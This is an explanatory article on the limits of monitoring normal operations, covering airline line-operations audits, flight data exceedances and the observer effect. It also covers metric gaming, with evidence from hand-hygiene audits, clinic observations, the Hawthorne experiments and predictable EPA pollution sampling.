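# Observer effects, metric gaming and other limits of normal-operations monitoring

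## How airlines monitor normal flights

Normal-operations monitoring is the systematic collection of data on routine work in which nothing has gone wrong, to find weaknesses before an accident. Airlines do it in three main ways. Trained observers ride in the cockpit on scheduled flights, software analyses the data that aircraft record on every trip, and crews voluntarily report events that worried them. Air traffic control has its own observation programme.

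Airlines began monitoring normal flights partly because accidents had become rare. Since the mid-1990s, commercial aviation has had fewer than one major safety breakdown per million flights, which leaves investigators little to learn from. Everyday practice can also move away from written procedures for years without visible harm.

### Drift and the normalization of deviance

The designers of an aviation system make assumptions about the equipment, how its users will be trained and what rules they will follow. Some of these assumptions fail in service. Equipment behaves differently than predicted, a procedure does not fit a busy cockpit, or managers add a new component without assessing its effect on the rest of the system. Crews adapt, usually in ways that keep flights running. Drift is the gradual separation of everyday practice from the procedures and assumptions behind the design.

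*Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*, a 2002 manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, makes the case for observing normal flights. It describes pilots' decisions as a compromise between safety and production, meaning the need to deliver passengers on time and at reasonable cost. According to the manual, the pressure for economy pushes even competent, well-meaning crews towards the limits of safe behaviour.

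Skipping a check can become normal when nothing goes wrong. When one pilot dials a new altitude into the autopilot, the other is supposed to verify it. A sample observation form in the ICAO manual describes a Boeing 757 crew who skipped this cross-check on several altitude changes between 10,000 feet and cruising altitude. The captain had seven years in his position on the aircraft type and the first officer had one month. The form is only an illustration, but such a lapse could become a habit. If every altitude they dialled was correct, the check would have caught nothing, so the crew might skip it again on the next quiet climb. The first officer could then carry the habit to other captains. Eventually, pilots who insist on the check could become the exception, and nobody would notice when someone dials the wrong altitude.

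In normalization of deviance, people come to accept a departure from procedure as normal because nothing bad has followed from it. ICAO traces such departures to clumsy procedures, poor equipment design and policies that do not fit daily operations. It acknowledges that the shortcuts mostly work, at least for a time. They are dangerous because the rest of the system still depends on the step that crews have stopped performing.

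### Why accident and incident reports miss it

An accident investigation works backwards from a failure and can show how particular behaviours combined with particular circumstances. ICAO regards such investigations as indispensable, since without accidents nobody would know which behaviours to count as unsafe. But investigating one flight cannot establish how many other crews do the same thing and land safely.

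Incident reports cover more flights but have a different weakness, because somebody has to decide that an event is worth reporting. Pilots know that something has gone wrong when they fly through an assigned altitude, but omitting a cross-check that their colleagues also omit seems normal to them. Even the most willing reporter may not recognise a problem after years of exposure to it. The reports that are filed tend to describe the outward error, leaving readers to guess its causes.

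A line check is a flight on which an examiner assesses a pilot, who can fail. Pilots therefore follow procedures closely during the check. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), examiners rarely see the shortcuts that experienced crews have learned. A line check can establish that a pilot knows the procedures, but not whether the pilot follows them on ordinary flights.

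### One landing in three records

In a hypothetical example based mostly on the same sample form, an airliner is descending towards a large airport in clear weather. The crew has prepared for one runway when, at 8,000 feet, the controller moves them to another because of slow traffic ahead. The captain reprograms the flight computer and retunes the radios while the inexperienced first officer flies. They run the checklists late and in a hurry. The aircraft goes above the desired descent path for a while, then returns to it. It passes 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet at the right speed, with its flaps and landing gear set. Just before touchdown it slips sideways and lands left of the centreline, but everyone gets off as usual.

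Suppose first that an observer from a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) is on board. In this programme, trained observers, most of them pilots, sit in the cockpit's spare seat on scheduled flights and record threats and errors, with no consequences for the crew. A threat is something outside the crew's control that they must manage, and an error is their own departure from procedure or intention. The observer would record the runway change as a threat that the crew managed well, the late checklists as an inconsequential error, and the off-centre landing as an "undesired aircraft state", LOSA's term for a position of unnecessary risk. The observer would also write a narrative describing how the two pilots divided the work, and might attribute the sideways slip to the first officer's inexperience.

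Of the three records, the LOSA observation contains the most information about how the crew worked, but it is also the rarest. The FAA recommends at least 50 observations per fleet and a new audit every three years. A fleet that makes 200 flights a day makes about 219,000 in that time, so 50 observations would cover roughly one flight in 4,400. The observer's figures are also approximate. The crew knows that the observer is there, so LOSA promises confidentiality and a right to refuse observation.

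Flight data monitoring (FDM) has the opposite strengths. It is the routine analysis of data recorded on ordinary flights, and is called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) in the United States and China. The recorder stores many values, including airspeed, descent rate, flap position and vertical acceleration, most of them once a second. An analyst could see how far above the path the aircraft went in the imagined landing, how long it stayed there, and how hard it touched down. The same data exist for the flights before and after it.

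The trace does not include the controller's instruction. Flight recorders have very limited capacity to register radio traffic, other aircraft, visibility, fatigue or teamwork, according to *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021), a guide by EOFDM, a voluntary forum of European operators. A rushed checklist and a careful one leave the same data if the switches end up in the same positions. The runway change could also produce a false finding. Software often tracks how far an aircraft strays from the localizer, a radio beam along the runway's extended centreline. FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes a crew that sidesteps to a parallel runway. The software registers a large deviation, which an analyst has to recognise as legitimate and discard.

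The third record is the crew's own report, if they file one. US airlines collect these reports through the Aviation Safety Action Program, under which pilots disclose events voluntarily. A report could explain what the pilots thought was happening and why they chose to continue, which neither the observer nor the recorder can establish with certainty. But this landing was uneventful by most standards, so the crew might well file nothing. If they did file a report, it would probably be about the late runway change. They wouldn't mention hurrying the checklists if everyone does that when busy.

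According to the FAA, FOQA gives the airplane's perspective, the reporting programme gives the pilot's, and LOSA gives that of a neutral third party. The checklist is the important detail for studying drift, because only the observer was likely to write it down.

### What the observation programmes have found

The University of Texas at Austin developed LOSA from 1991 with FAA funding. The trade publication AIN (2018) reported that The LOSA Collaborative, an organisation that grew out of that work, had helped more than 80 operators run nearly 150 audits with 25,000 observations by the end of 2018.

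ICAO gives results from one airline, where observers covered 100 flight segments between 1996 and 1998. They recorded errors on 74% of the segments, and 85% of the errors had no consequence. In the 1996 observations, 34.2% of approaches failed to meet all of the airline's criteria for a stabilized approach, which set limits on such things as speed, descent rate, flight path and engine power at given heights. An airline that waited for incident reports could not have learned that figure. After the airline revised its procedures and training, the share fell to 13.1% in 1998. It had also changed the criteria (ICAO describes the later ones as stricter), so the two percentages are not fully comparable. However, its flight data showed a similar decline, which makes it less likely that crews had merely learned to perform for observers. These results come from a single airline that had pioneered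 the method, and ICAO published them in a manual written to promote it.

The Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS) is the counterpart in air traffic control. An observer sits near a controller for about an hour, takes brief notes and afterwards describes the threats and errors and how the controller dealt with them. Controllers may refuse to be observed, and the observer doesn't record their names or the date. If a reportable incident occurs, the observer ends the session and the survey excludes its data. The ordinary reporting system handles the incident instead.

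### How software finds an exceedance

Analysts cannot read every trace, so software searches for exceedances. An exceedance is an event that monitoring software logs when a recorded value passes a set threshold, often for a minimum time. Its definition normally has four parts:

- a parameter, such as airspeed, together with the part of the flight in which the software should look at it;
- a threshold;
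- a minimum duration, which EOFDM calls the "confirmation time";
- one or more severity levels.

For an upper limit, the software logs an event if the recorded value p(t) stays above the threshold θ for at least τ seconds during the relevant part of the flight. This minimum duration filters out faulty spikes in the data and deviations too brief to matter.

The FAA lists dozens of events in this form and leaves each airline to set the numbers. One event detects aircraft that exceed 250 knots while climbing below 10,000 feet. Suppose an airline chooses a minimum duration of five seconds. If a flight's speed is 249, 252, 255, 256, 253 and 250 knots in successive seconds, only four readings are above the limit, so the software doesn't log an exceedance. It does log one for a flight that holds 251 knots for ten seconds, although that flight's peak speed is lower.

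Severity levels come from further thresholds on the same parameter. In one scheme for the Airbus A319, the software compares airspeed at 1,000 feet on approach with the target approach speed. More than 15 knots above the target is a low-severity event, more than 20 is medium and more than 31 is high. With a target of 135 knots, the thresholds are 150, 155 and 166 knots, so an approach at 149 knots is not counted.

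An airline's response depends on how far a flight exceeds a limit. For bank angle, the FAA gives the example of an airline that counts flights beyond 45 degrees but reviews each one that reaches 60. To contact the crew, the airline must go through a gatekeeper, usually a captain chosen by the pilots' association, who is the only person able to link the data to names.

Severity measures how far a value went past its limit, and EOFDM warns against treating it as a measure of risk. An aircraft that crosses the start of the runway much too fast is in little immediate danger if the runway is far longer than it needs, while a near-collision with a vehicle on the ground may leave no clear trace in the data. An analyst has to add the weather, the traffic and the crew's account before anyone can judge how dangerous an event was.

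Airlines can also monitor flights without thresholds. The software can save a value from every flight, such as the maximum speed on final approach, and plot the whole distribution. The FAA recommends these measurements for establishing what is normal in a fleet, and they also show changes in flights that never trigger an event.

### Exceedances are routine

Most flights have at least one exceedance, although the word suggests something unusual. A NASA team followed 44 short-haul A319 and A320 pilots as they worked a fixed cycle of duties. The cycle began with five days of short, easy duty as a baseline and continued with blocks of early starts, midday starts with many flights, and late finishes. At least one exceedance occurred on 82% of the flights, and the average was 2.58 per flight.

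On baseline days, the average flight had 1.99 exceedances, of which 1.73 were low severity and 0.08 were high severity. The average rose to 2.74 on early starts and 2.81 on midday starts, both statistically significant increases. Late duties averaged 2.73, but that difference from the baseline was not significant. The counts therefore varied with working conditions, which is some evidence that they reflect more than random variation.

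Exceedances are harder to interpret. The most frequent event in the study concerned brake temperature, which might depend on the length of the stop between flights and on how the pilots used the brakes. The researchers concluded that they would need other sources, such as pilot reports and maintenance records, to determine which exceedances reflect human performance. Because an airline cannot treat every exceedance as an alarm, it counts them, compares the rates between airports or fleets and over time, and examines only the severe cases individually.

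Monitoring of this kind can mislead in three ways. People who know they are being observed may work differently than usual, which is the observer effect. People with a threshold to meet may steer their results just inside it without making the work any safer, which is a form of metric gaming. And some drift from procedure, such as nobody performing the altitude cross-check any more, may never appear in the recorded data.

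## How an observer in the cockpit changes what crews do

In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots applied their training on ordinary flights. It had developed a new course in crew resource management, which teaches pilots to communicate, share work and cross-check each other. Delta's only evidence came from simulator sessions and line checks, and many managers doubted that these reflected how crews normally worked together, so the airline asked the University of Texas to help it observe scheduled flights.

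Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) recall in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* that the developers worried most about whether pilots would feel comfortable enough to fly normally in front of an observer. Pilots who mistook the audit for another line check might fake good behaviour and defeat its purpose. The developers therefore wrote to the pilots, stressing that the observations were not checks and that all the data would go directly to the university. Observers then covered more than 450 flights in three months.

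An observer can change a flight in several ways. A crew that usually recites a checklist from memory may fake compliance by reading it aloud. Another crew may have nothing to hide but concentrate harder, and so make fewer slips. The captain may also decide to do more of the flying. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes a NASA study in which Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 scheduled flights from the cockpit. Pilots commonly take turns at the controls, but captains flew 37 of the 60. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers suggest that captains may have taken over because of bad weather, or because they learned they would be observed.

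### What the safeguards are for

LOSA's developers drew up ten conditions that an audit has to meet, and about half of them exist to win the pilots' trust.

The observer asks the crew for permission before each flight. If they decline, the observer finds another flight without questioning them. An examiner does not ask permission, so the crew can tell from the request that this is not a check. Crews rarely refuse, according to Klinect and colleagues, and every crew that Berman approached agreed. Refusals can still bias the results if the crews who refuse fly differently from the rest. Suppose 10 crews in 100 refuse, and they would have flown a poor approach on 20% of flights, compared with 10% for the other crews. The audit would find a rate of 10% when the true figure was 11%.

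That error is small, but many refusals would point to a larger problem. If many pilots refuse, the developers recommend suspending the audit immediately, because pilots evidently do not trust it. Pilots who reluctantly agreed would probably be guarded too. A low number of refusals is weaker evidence of trust, since some pilots may agree only because they worry that refusing looks suspicious.

Anonymity protects the crew after the flight. Observers do not write down names, flight numbers or dates, and the airline sees results only for a fleet or for the whole company. A manager who wanted to punish someone could not identify the flight. But the observer has met the crew and may work with them again, so anonymity reduces the crew's fear of discipline more than their wish to impress a colleague.

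Managers and the pilots' association also sign an agreement that the data will stay confidential and nobody will use them for discipline. Every pilot receives a copy. Pilots might not trust a promise from management alone, but their association has reason to object if the airline breaks it. The LOSA Collaborative will not work with an airline without a signed agreement. In 2003, after more than 2,200 observed flights, it knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot because of a LOSA observation.

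Joseph and Moulin (2005), in *State of the Art LOSA*, a review for the French civil aviation authority, objected that LOSA's developers did not guarantee a blame-free response to deliberate violations. This may have left a gap in the protection for pilots, and those who suspected it would have had the most reason to hide such violations.

Most observers are ordinary line pilots from the same airline. Managers and the pilots' association each draw up a list of candidates, and only people on both lists can serve. This reduces the examiner's authority in the cockpit but may not remove it, because examiners and instructors may also take part if they set that role aside. The FAA advises airlines to schedule observers as passengers and never as part of the operating crew. Good observers take brief notes and write the full account later. They can't be completely passive, because they must speak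 up if they see serious danger. As an observer, Berman had to raise a safety concern a few times.

Feedback from an audit mainly affects how crews behave in the next one. The airline tells its pilots what the observers found and what it will change. A pilot who has seen the company fix a clumsy checklist has a reason to let an observer see the next problem. Flight Safety Digest's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005) quotes Don Gunther, who directed human factors and safety at Continental Airlines. He said that pilots first accepted observers because the programme could not harm them, but that in later audits most openly welcomed them after seeing improvements.

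The FAA also recommends waiting at least a year after a major accident before observing crews, because pilots will be too sensitive to observation until then. It warns that pilots who think management is spying on them will give an "angel" performance. Klinect and colleagues write that without trust, the airline has paid for an elaborate line check.

### What crews do in front of observers

Crews do not hide every violation from observers. By 2013, The LOSA Collaborative had collected more than 20,000 observations at more than 70 airlines, and observers had recorded at least one intentional violation of procedure on 49% of the flights. The most common included leaving out altitude callouts, performing checklists from memory and failing to abandon an approach when the rules required it. Werfelman (2013) reports these findings in *Intentionally Noncompliant*, an article on a talk by James Klinect,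 the organisation's chief executive.

In one case, an observer was in the cockpit of a Boeing 777 on final approach at 2,800 feet when the controller told the crew to maintain 160 knots. The captain told the first officer to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet. The first officer offered to set 160 knots anyway, but the captain insisted and never told the controller what he was doing. Klinect said that some crews openly discuss their plan to break a procedure, often because they think it will save time.

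Berman also recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, although he counted even trivial ones and some that circumstances may have forced on the crew. On 140 occasions, a pilot omitted or was late making the call that warns of 1,000 feet to go before the aircraft levels off. Pilots trying to look perfect would surely have remembered this call more often, since it is easy to make and an observer would easily notice its absence.

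But these may be the habits pilots have least reason to hide. If nobody at an airline makes a certain callout any more, a crew may not realise that omitting it looks bad. Normalization of deviance would therefore make some drift easier to observe. The observer effect is probably stronger for conduct pilots still consider wrong. US rules, for example, forbid non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight, and a talkative crew could easily stay quiet for one landing. The 49% figure does not measure how often crews do this.

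LOSA's count of intentional violations may include some honest mistakes, because observers infer intent from what they see and hear. If a crew misses the same call four or five times in one phase of flight, the observer records a single intentional violation. Klinect acknowledged that this was imperfect, because observers "can't get in the guy's head". Dismukes and Berman did not try to separate deliberate deviations from accidental ones, because they could rarely infer intent with confidence.

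Joseph and Moulin argued that observers should talk to the pilots after the flight, because nobody can reliably tell a violation from a lapse by observation alone. LOSA's designers had rejected such a debriefing, arguing that it would make crews feel assessed and that the pilots' remarks could contaminate the data. Observers would learn more about that flight from a debriefing, but crews who expected to explain themselves might fly the next one more carefully.

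Some indirect evidence suggests that the observations capture real differences between crews. Crews made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors on flights with no intentional violations, 3.9 on flights with one, and 7.5 on flights with two or more. Such large differences would be surprising if every crew were putting on the same careful performance for the observer. But observers might have contributed to the pattern by looking harder for errors after they saw a violation.

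*The link between safety attitudes and observed performance in flight operations* compared observations with a questionnaire that the same crews completed. Crews who thought well of their airline's safety culture committed fewer violations and caught more of their errors, and the differences were generally a standard deviation or more. This supports the observations, because the results from two separate methods were consistent about which crews were better. Again, there may be another explanation, since pilots who are keen to make a good impression may give favourable answers and also fly carefully for an observer.

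### What pilots expect they would do

In April 2023, Lee and Lee surveyed pilots at one Korean airline about how they would behave on a LOSA flight (*Factors Affecting LOSA Data Quality*, 2023). They analysed responses from 122 pilots, 66 captains and 56 first officers, who answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The strongest result was that pilots expected to fly more normally with an observer who had never been a manager or examiner than with one who had (average answer 4.98). They also expected to fly more normally if the pilots' union ran the audit instead of the airline's safety department (4.92), or if the observer was a first officer rather than an experienced captain (4.25). Pilots expected to concentrate about as usual if they understood LOSA's purpose (4.10) or trusted its promises of confidentiality and no punishment (4.12).

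These answers agree with the reasoning behind LOSA's safeguards, but they are expectations. The researchers acknowledge that they did not observe any flights, which is a limitation because pilots may not know how much they change their behavior when someone sits behind them.

The questions were also leading. The questionnaire began by explaining LOSA's purpose and its rules on confidentiality and punishment. One item then asked pilots whether they thought they would concentrate about as usual if they took part with a good understanding of that purpose, which is easiest to answer with "yes". The researchers tested whether each average was above the scale's midpoint of 3. All seven hypotheses were supported, but a general tendency to agree would have produced the same result.

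The published mean and variance imply that the answers about the observer's background were almost unanimous, with 121 pilots choosing 5 and one choosing 3. Pilots probably differ more than that in how they react to an examiner. The result is good evidence that pilots at this airline regard former examiners as a reason to be careful, but it cannot establish how many fewer deviations crews make when one is on board.

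### Observed flights and recorded flights

Flight recorders offer a better test, because they run whether or not an observer is present. If crews fly more carefully for observers, LOSA should show a lower rate of unstable approaches than flight data do. Observed crews should also be more likely to respond correctly to an unstable approach, usually with a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again).

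The nearest thing to such a comparison comes from a Flight Safety Foundation project on why crews so rarely go around. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that crews comply with go-around policies on only about 3% of unstable approaches. An earlier presentation by Curtis, *Go Around Decision Making*, puts figures from several sources side by side, including ASIAS, a US programme that pools safety data from airlines. The table adds the later LOSA figures that Klinect gave in 2013.

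| Source of the figures | Approaches that were unstable | Unstable approaches that led to a go-around |
|---|---|---|
| LOSA, cited by Curtis | 3.4% | 4% |
| Airbus study, cited by Curtis | 4% | 3% |
| ASIAS analysis, cited by Curtis | not given | 3% |
| LOSA archive, reported by Werfelman | 4% | 3% |

The figures are very close, but Curtis's slides do not define an unstable approach or explain how Airbus and ASIAS obtained their numbers. Both probably used recorded flight data, though the similarity means little if they counted different things.

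Klinect gave LOSA's definition, which applies to the last 1,000 feet of descent when pilots are flying by instruments in cloud or poor visibility, and to the last 500 feet in good visibility. Below that height, the aircraft must be no more than 5 knots below or 10 knots above its target speed, descend no faster than 1,000 feet per minute, and stay close to the radio beams that mark the runway's centreline and the descent path.

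Other definitions would classify the same flight differently. The Airbus A319 scheme described earlier logs an event if the aircraft is more than 15 knots too fast at 1,000 feet. Suppose the target speed is 135 knots and an aircraft passes 1,000 feet at 148. In cloud, a LOSA observer would count the approach as unstable, but the software would log nothing. At 152 knots in clear weather, the software would log an event, but the observer would not count the approach as unstable if the aircraft met all the criteria by 500 feet.

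Weather also makes a large difference. *Greater Leverage* (Rosenkrans, 2013) reports that in flight data from North American business aircraft, unstable approaches were 20 times more likely in visual conditions than in instrument conditions. If an airline's rates were 4% in visual conditions and 0.2% in instrument conditions, its overall rate would be 3.6% in a sample where 90% of approaches were visual and 2.5% where 60% were, even if crews flew exactly the same way. An audit in a sunny month could easily conceal an observer effect of that size.

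Even two sets of observations can differ widely. In 60 flights, Berman noted 11 unstable approaches with omitted callouts, and eight of them were still unstable after the last point at which the crew should have corrected them. Those eight are 13% of the flights, more than three times the rate in the LOSA archive. The sample is small and comes from only three airlines, so chance and local conditions might account for much of the gap. How the observer counts also matters. Berman found that crews caught or discussed only 18% of their deviations, compared with 36% of errors in an earlier LOSA study. He and Dismukes thought this was partly because he included very minor deviations, which most LOSA observers probably leave out.

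The go-around figures are more informative than the rates of unstable approaches. Crews flew unstable approaches on about 4% of 20,000 observed flights, or about 800, and went around on 3% of those, or about 24. They landed from the other 776 or so with an observer watching. If observers strongly affected this decision, the go-around rate in LOSA should be well above the 3% found elsewhere, but it is also about 3%.

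However, pilots may not feel that they have anything to hide here. In the go-around project's survey, pilots considered the criteria unrealistic and saw no penalty for ignoring them, because management did not seem concerned. The figures therefore suggest that observers have little effect on a violation the industry already tolerates, but that result cannot be extended to violations that would embarrass a pilot.

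No controlled experiment seems to have settled how an observer changes what crews do. An airline could randomly assign flights to carry a LOSA observer, an examiner or nobody in the spare seat, then apply the same definition of an unstable approach to the recorded data from all three groups. LOSA's anonymity complicates this, because observers leave out details that would link their notes to a recording. But a trusted analyst would need only a list of which flights carried an observer or examiner, and could publish averages without seeing any notes. The recorded data would still leave out checklists and callouts, where the observer effect could well be larger.

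Observing the same crews repeatedly would also help, since people may relax once they are used to an observer. Dismukes and Berman planned to do this with more crews, but scheduling problems limited them to two. They found no correlation between the number of deviations and flight length, but this is weak evidence about whether crews relax, because the extra time on a long flight is mostly cruise, when there are fewer procedures to get wrong.

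Readers looking for more on validity could start with Klinect's 2005 dissertation on LOSA, which the FAA lists as a reference, and the dissertation *Normal operations safety survey*, which deals with the validity and reliability of observations in air traffic control.

### When better behaviour looks like a safer airline

A constant observer effect would matter less to an airline that only wants to know whether it is improving, because each audit would underestimate the problem by the same proportion and the trend would still be correct. The trend becomes misleading when the effect changes between audits.

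Let p be the true rate of some deviation on unobserved flights, and let s be the share that crews suppress when an observer is present. They may do this deliberately or simply by taking more care. The observed rate is then:

p(1 − s)

Suppose an airline runs two audits and the true deviation rate is 10% both times. In the first, crews suppress 30% of deviations while being observed, so observers find a rate of 10% × 0.7 = 7%. By the second, pilots have learned what the observers look for and suppress 50%, so the observed rate is 5%. The airline would report an improvement of almost 30%, although nothing had changed on ordinary flights.

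Continental's results are the best-known example of improvement between audits. The airline first audited threats and errors in 1996, then changed its procedures and trained every pilot in managing errors. Klinect and colleagues quote Gunther as reporting a 70% drop by the 2000 audit in approaches that did not meet the airline's criteria for a stabilized approach.

Accounts of these audits disagree on the details. Flight Safety Digest dates Continental's first systemwide audit of this kind to 2000 and the second to 2004. It also describes a 70% fall over three years at an unnamed US airline, but that figure covers only unstabilized approaches that crews continued below 1,000 feet. If this is the same result, some of the improvement may have come from crews abandoning bad approaches earlier. The unnamed airline had also revised its procedures for stabilized approaches, which could have affected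 what observers counted.

Taking the 70% at face value, the formula gives the change in the true rate under different assumptions about suppression:

| Suppressed in the first audit | Suppressed in the second audit | True fall in non-conforming approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 30% | 50% | 58% |
| 30% | 79% | none |
| 50% | 30% | 79% |

The observer effect could explain the whole improvement only if it became very strong. Even if crews had suppressed nothing in the first audit, they would have had to suppress 70% of non-conforming approaches in the second. That seems unlikely in view of the LOSA archive. Observers recorded an intentional violation on 49% of flights, so even if every flight would otherwise have had one, their presence cannot have eliminated violations on more than 51%. (This assumes that they judged intent correctly, and crews could still have hidden some violations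 while committing others.)

An observer's presence should reduce unstable approaches less than it reduces deliberate violations. Klinect attributed seven in ten of the unstable approaches in the archive to poor hand flying, and being watched does not make a pilot better at it. Extra care would help somewhat, for example if the crew slowed down earlier, but it would be extraordinary for an observer's presence to prevent 70% of unstable approaches.

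It is less clear whether suppression rose or fell. Gunther's account of pilots welcoming the observers suggests that it fell, in which case the 70% would understate Continental's improvement. But the airline had told every pilot in the new training what it wanted to see, so pilots could have been more relaxed about the observer and still have known which behaviour to display.

Smaller improvements can much more easily appear by accident. In an FAA example, an airline's unstable approaches fall from 16% to 12% between two audits, and the airline concludes that its changes have worked. A rise in suppression from 30% to 47.5% would produce the same figures with no real change. Chance could also explain them. If each audit covered 300 flights, the airline would be comparing 48 unstable approaches with 36, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

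## Observer effects measured in hospitals, factories and pollution monitoring

Hospitals, factories and environmental agencies have come closer than airlines to measuring the observer effect, because some of them have a second record that continues when nobody is watching. Sensors in a soap dispenser count every use, whether or not an auditor is present. A satellite can measure air pollution on days when the monitors on the ground are off.

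### The Hawthorne experiments

The observer effect is commonly called the Hawthorne effect, after the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the lighting there to see whether it affected the output of women who assembled telephone relays and wound coils of wire. In the famous version, output rose with every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the women were responding to the attention.

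*Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (Levitt and List, 2009) analyzes the original lighting data, which researchers had for decades believed destroyed until Levitt and List found the records in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The data did not show the famous pattern. The engineers always changed the lights on a Sunday, when the factory was closed, so the first day under new lighting was a Monday. Output rose sharply on those Mondays because Saturday output was very low, but it rose just as much on Mondays when nobody had changed the lights. Output also fell when the experiments paused for the summer. Losing the researchers' attention probably doesn't explain this, because in the second summer output also fell in two rooms where the experiments had ended long before.

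Levitt and List did find hints of a smaller effect. Output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before they began, even after allowing for light levels and trends over time, but the difference disappeared when they added controls for conditions in each room and month. Workers also seemed to respond more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled and told them about, than to natural light, but a typical change in artificial light altered output by less than 1%. The original experiments are therefore weak evidence for the Hawthorne effect, and later studies are much more useful for estimating its size.

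### Hand washing with and without an auditor

Hospitals usually measure hand hygiene by sending an auditor to a ward to count how often staff clean their hands when they should. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley and colleagues, 2014) tested this method in two units of a Canadian hospital. For eight months, an electronic system recorded every use of soap and hand rub. It also tracked the auditors, so the researchers knew which dispensers an auditor could see.

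| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of sight, at the same time | 1.48 |
| Same dispensers, 1–5 minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| Same dispensers, a week earlier | 1.07 |

Staff used the dispensers about two and a half times as often once an auditor could see them. The comparison with the minutes before the auditor arrived is especially useful because, if auditors had chosen busy times, the dispensers would already have been in heavy use.

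The increase occurred only in the hallways. The researchers found no significant change inside patient rooms, where auditors seldom went. The study covered only 12 audits, and EHS Today's *Hand hygiene greatly improves when auditors are present* reports that 60 health workers had volunteered for it. The volunteers knew about the research, so they may have washed their hands more than usual even with no auditor in sight, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one.

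Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, combined direct observation with dispenser counts in a German intensive care unit. A trained student openly observed two rooms in ten sessions, each from 6:30 to 9:00 a.m., while Wi-Fi dispensers recorded every use. Between 7:00 and 8:00, staff cleaned their hands 2.56 times per patient with the student there, compared with 1.37 times in the same rooms on other days. Dispenser counts do not show how often staff cleaned their hands when the rules required it.

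The student found that staff followed the rules on 70% of occasions. To estimate compliance without an observer, the researchers reduced this figure by 24%, which gave 53%. However, their averages for the full sessions were 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the student and 2.6 without, a drop of one third, which would reduce the 70% to about 47%. Both estimates assume that staff had as many occasions to clean their hands on days without the student as on days with the student.

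In the formula used earlier for airline audits, s is the share of deviations that people suppress in front of an observer. Staff failed to clean their hands on 30% of occasions with the student present and on an estimated 47–53% without, which gives an s of 36–43%. The airline examples assumed values of 30% and 50%, which look plausible for a simple task such as hand washing.

Other hospitals have found similar differences. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that human observers in a São Paulo intensive care unit recorded 64.7% compliance in one phase of the study. An electronic system recorded 40.3% when no observer was present, based on 26,421 occasions. By the same calculation, staff suppressed about 41% of their lapses when observed. Some of the difference may have other causes, since the electronic system ran day and night. When both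 methods monitored the same period, the electronic figure was slightly higher than the human one, so the system was not simply missing occasions when staff cleaned their hands.

*Hand hygiene compliance rates* reports that auditors on a surgical ward overestimated compliance by 32 percentage points in 2014 and 31 in 2015. They collected an average of only 255 observations per quarter, while an automated system collected more than 147,000.

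### How quickly people return to normal

An auditor's effect on hand washing ends soon after the auditor leaves. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, used electronic monitoring on two transplant wards and found that the effect was temporary. In the German unit, staff returned to their usual rate immediately after each observation session. They had received extra training just before the study and evidently knew what to do, so Rahe and colleagues doubt that more training would help much.

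People may also relax while the observer is still there. Leonard and Masatu (2006) studied this among clinicians in the Arusha region of Tanzania in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*. A doctor from the research team sat in on consultations. To learn what had happened before the team arrived, the researchers asked departing patients whether the clinician had carried out the steps in the national protocol, such as asking how long they had been ill or taking their temperature.

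Quality was steady before the team arrived, rose by 13 percentage points when it arrived, and then declined. Between the 10th and 15th consultations, quality was close to its earlier level, although the observer was still in the room.

Leonard and Masatu (2008) describe the design in more detail in a later paper, *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap*. They interviewed 320 patients at 11 facilities, of whom 211 had seen one of the 12 clinicians the team observed. The rest had seen colleagues at the same facilities whom nobody observed. The colleagues' quality of care did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that the decline was due to tiredness or to easier cases later in the day, since these should have affected the colleagues too.

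The timing of the decline is less certain. The researchers had data on an average of only 11 consultations per clinician after the team arrived, so the figures for later consultations depend on few patients. In a larger sample of 80 clinicians and more than 1,100 consultations, which had no data from before the team arrived, clinicians on average also did less of what the protocol required as the observation continued.

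Leonard and Masatu suggest that the clinicians relaxed because the observer sat passively and gave no feedback, so they had little reason to keep trying to impress. Staff will not relax at the same speed everywhere. In the German intensive care unit, they cleaned their hands more than usual throughout each two-and-a-half-hour session, possibly because the student was visibly recording whether they did so.

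### When people can predict the observation

Under the US Clean Air Act, counties have to keep particle pollution below national limits. Measuring it involves collecting filters and analysing them in a laboratory, so to save money the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites sample only once every six days. It publishes each year's sampling dates in advance.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to study the air around 1,193 sites that monitored pollution one day in every six. The air was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days. Traffic follows a seven-day week and weather has no fixed schedule, so neither should produce a six-day cycle.

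Several checks suggest that the schedule caused the difference. Zou found no six-day cycle around sites that sampled every day, or around monitors that followed the same six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, the difference around it disappeared, even though the EPA's calendar still listed the dates on which it would have sampled.

The 1.6% difference is small, but it is an average that includes many places with no reason to act. The difference was more than 7% in counties where the previous month's fine-particle level had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and there was none where recent pollution was far below the limit. If pollution at ground level differed by 7%, a monitor could record 14.5 micrograms on the days it sampled while the air averaged about 15.5 on the others.

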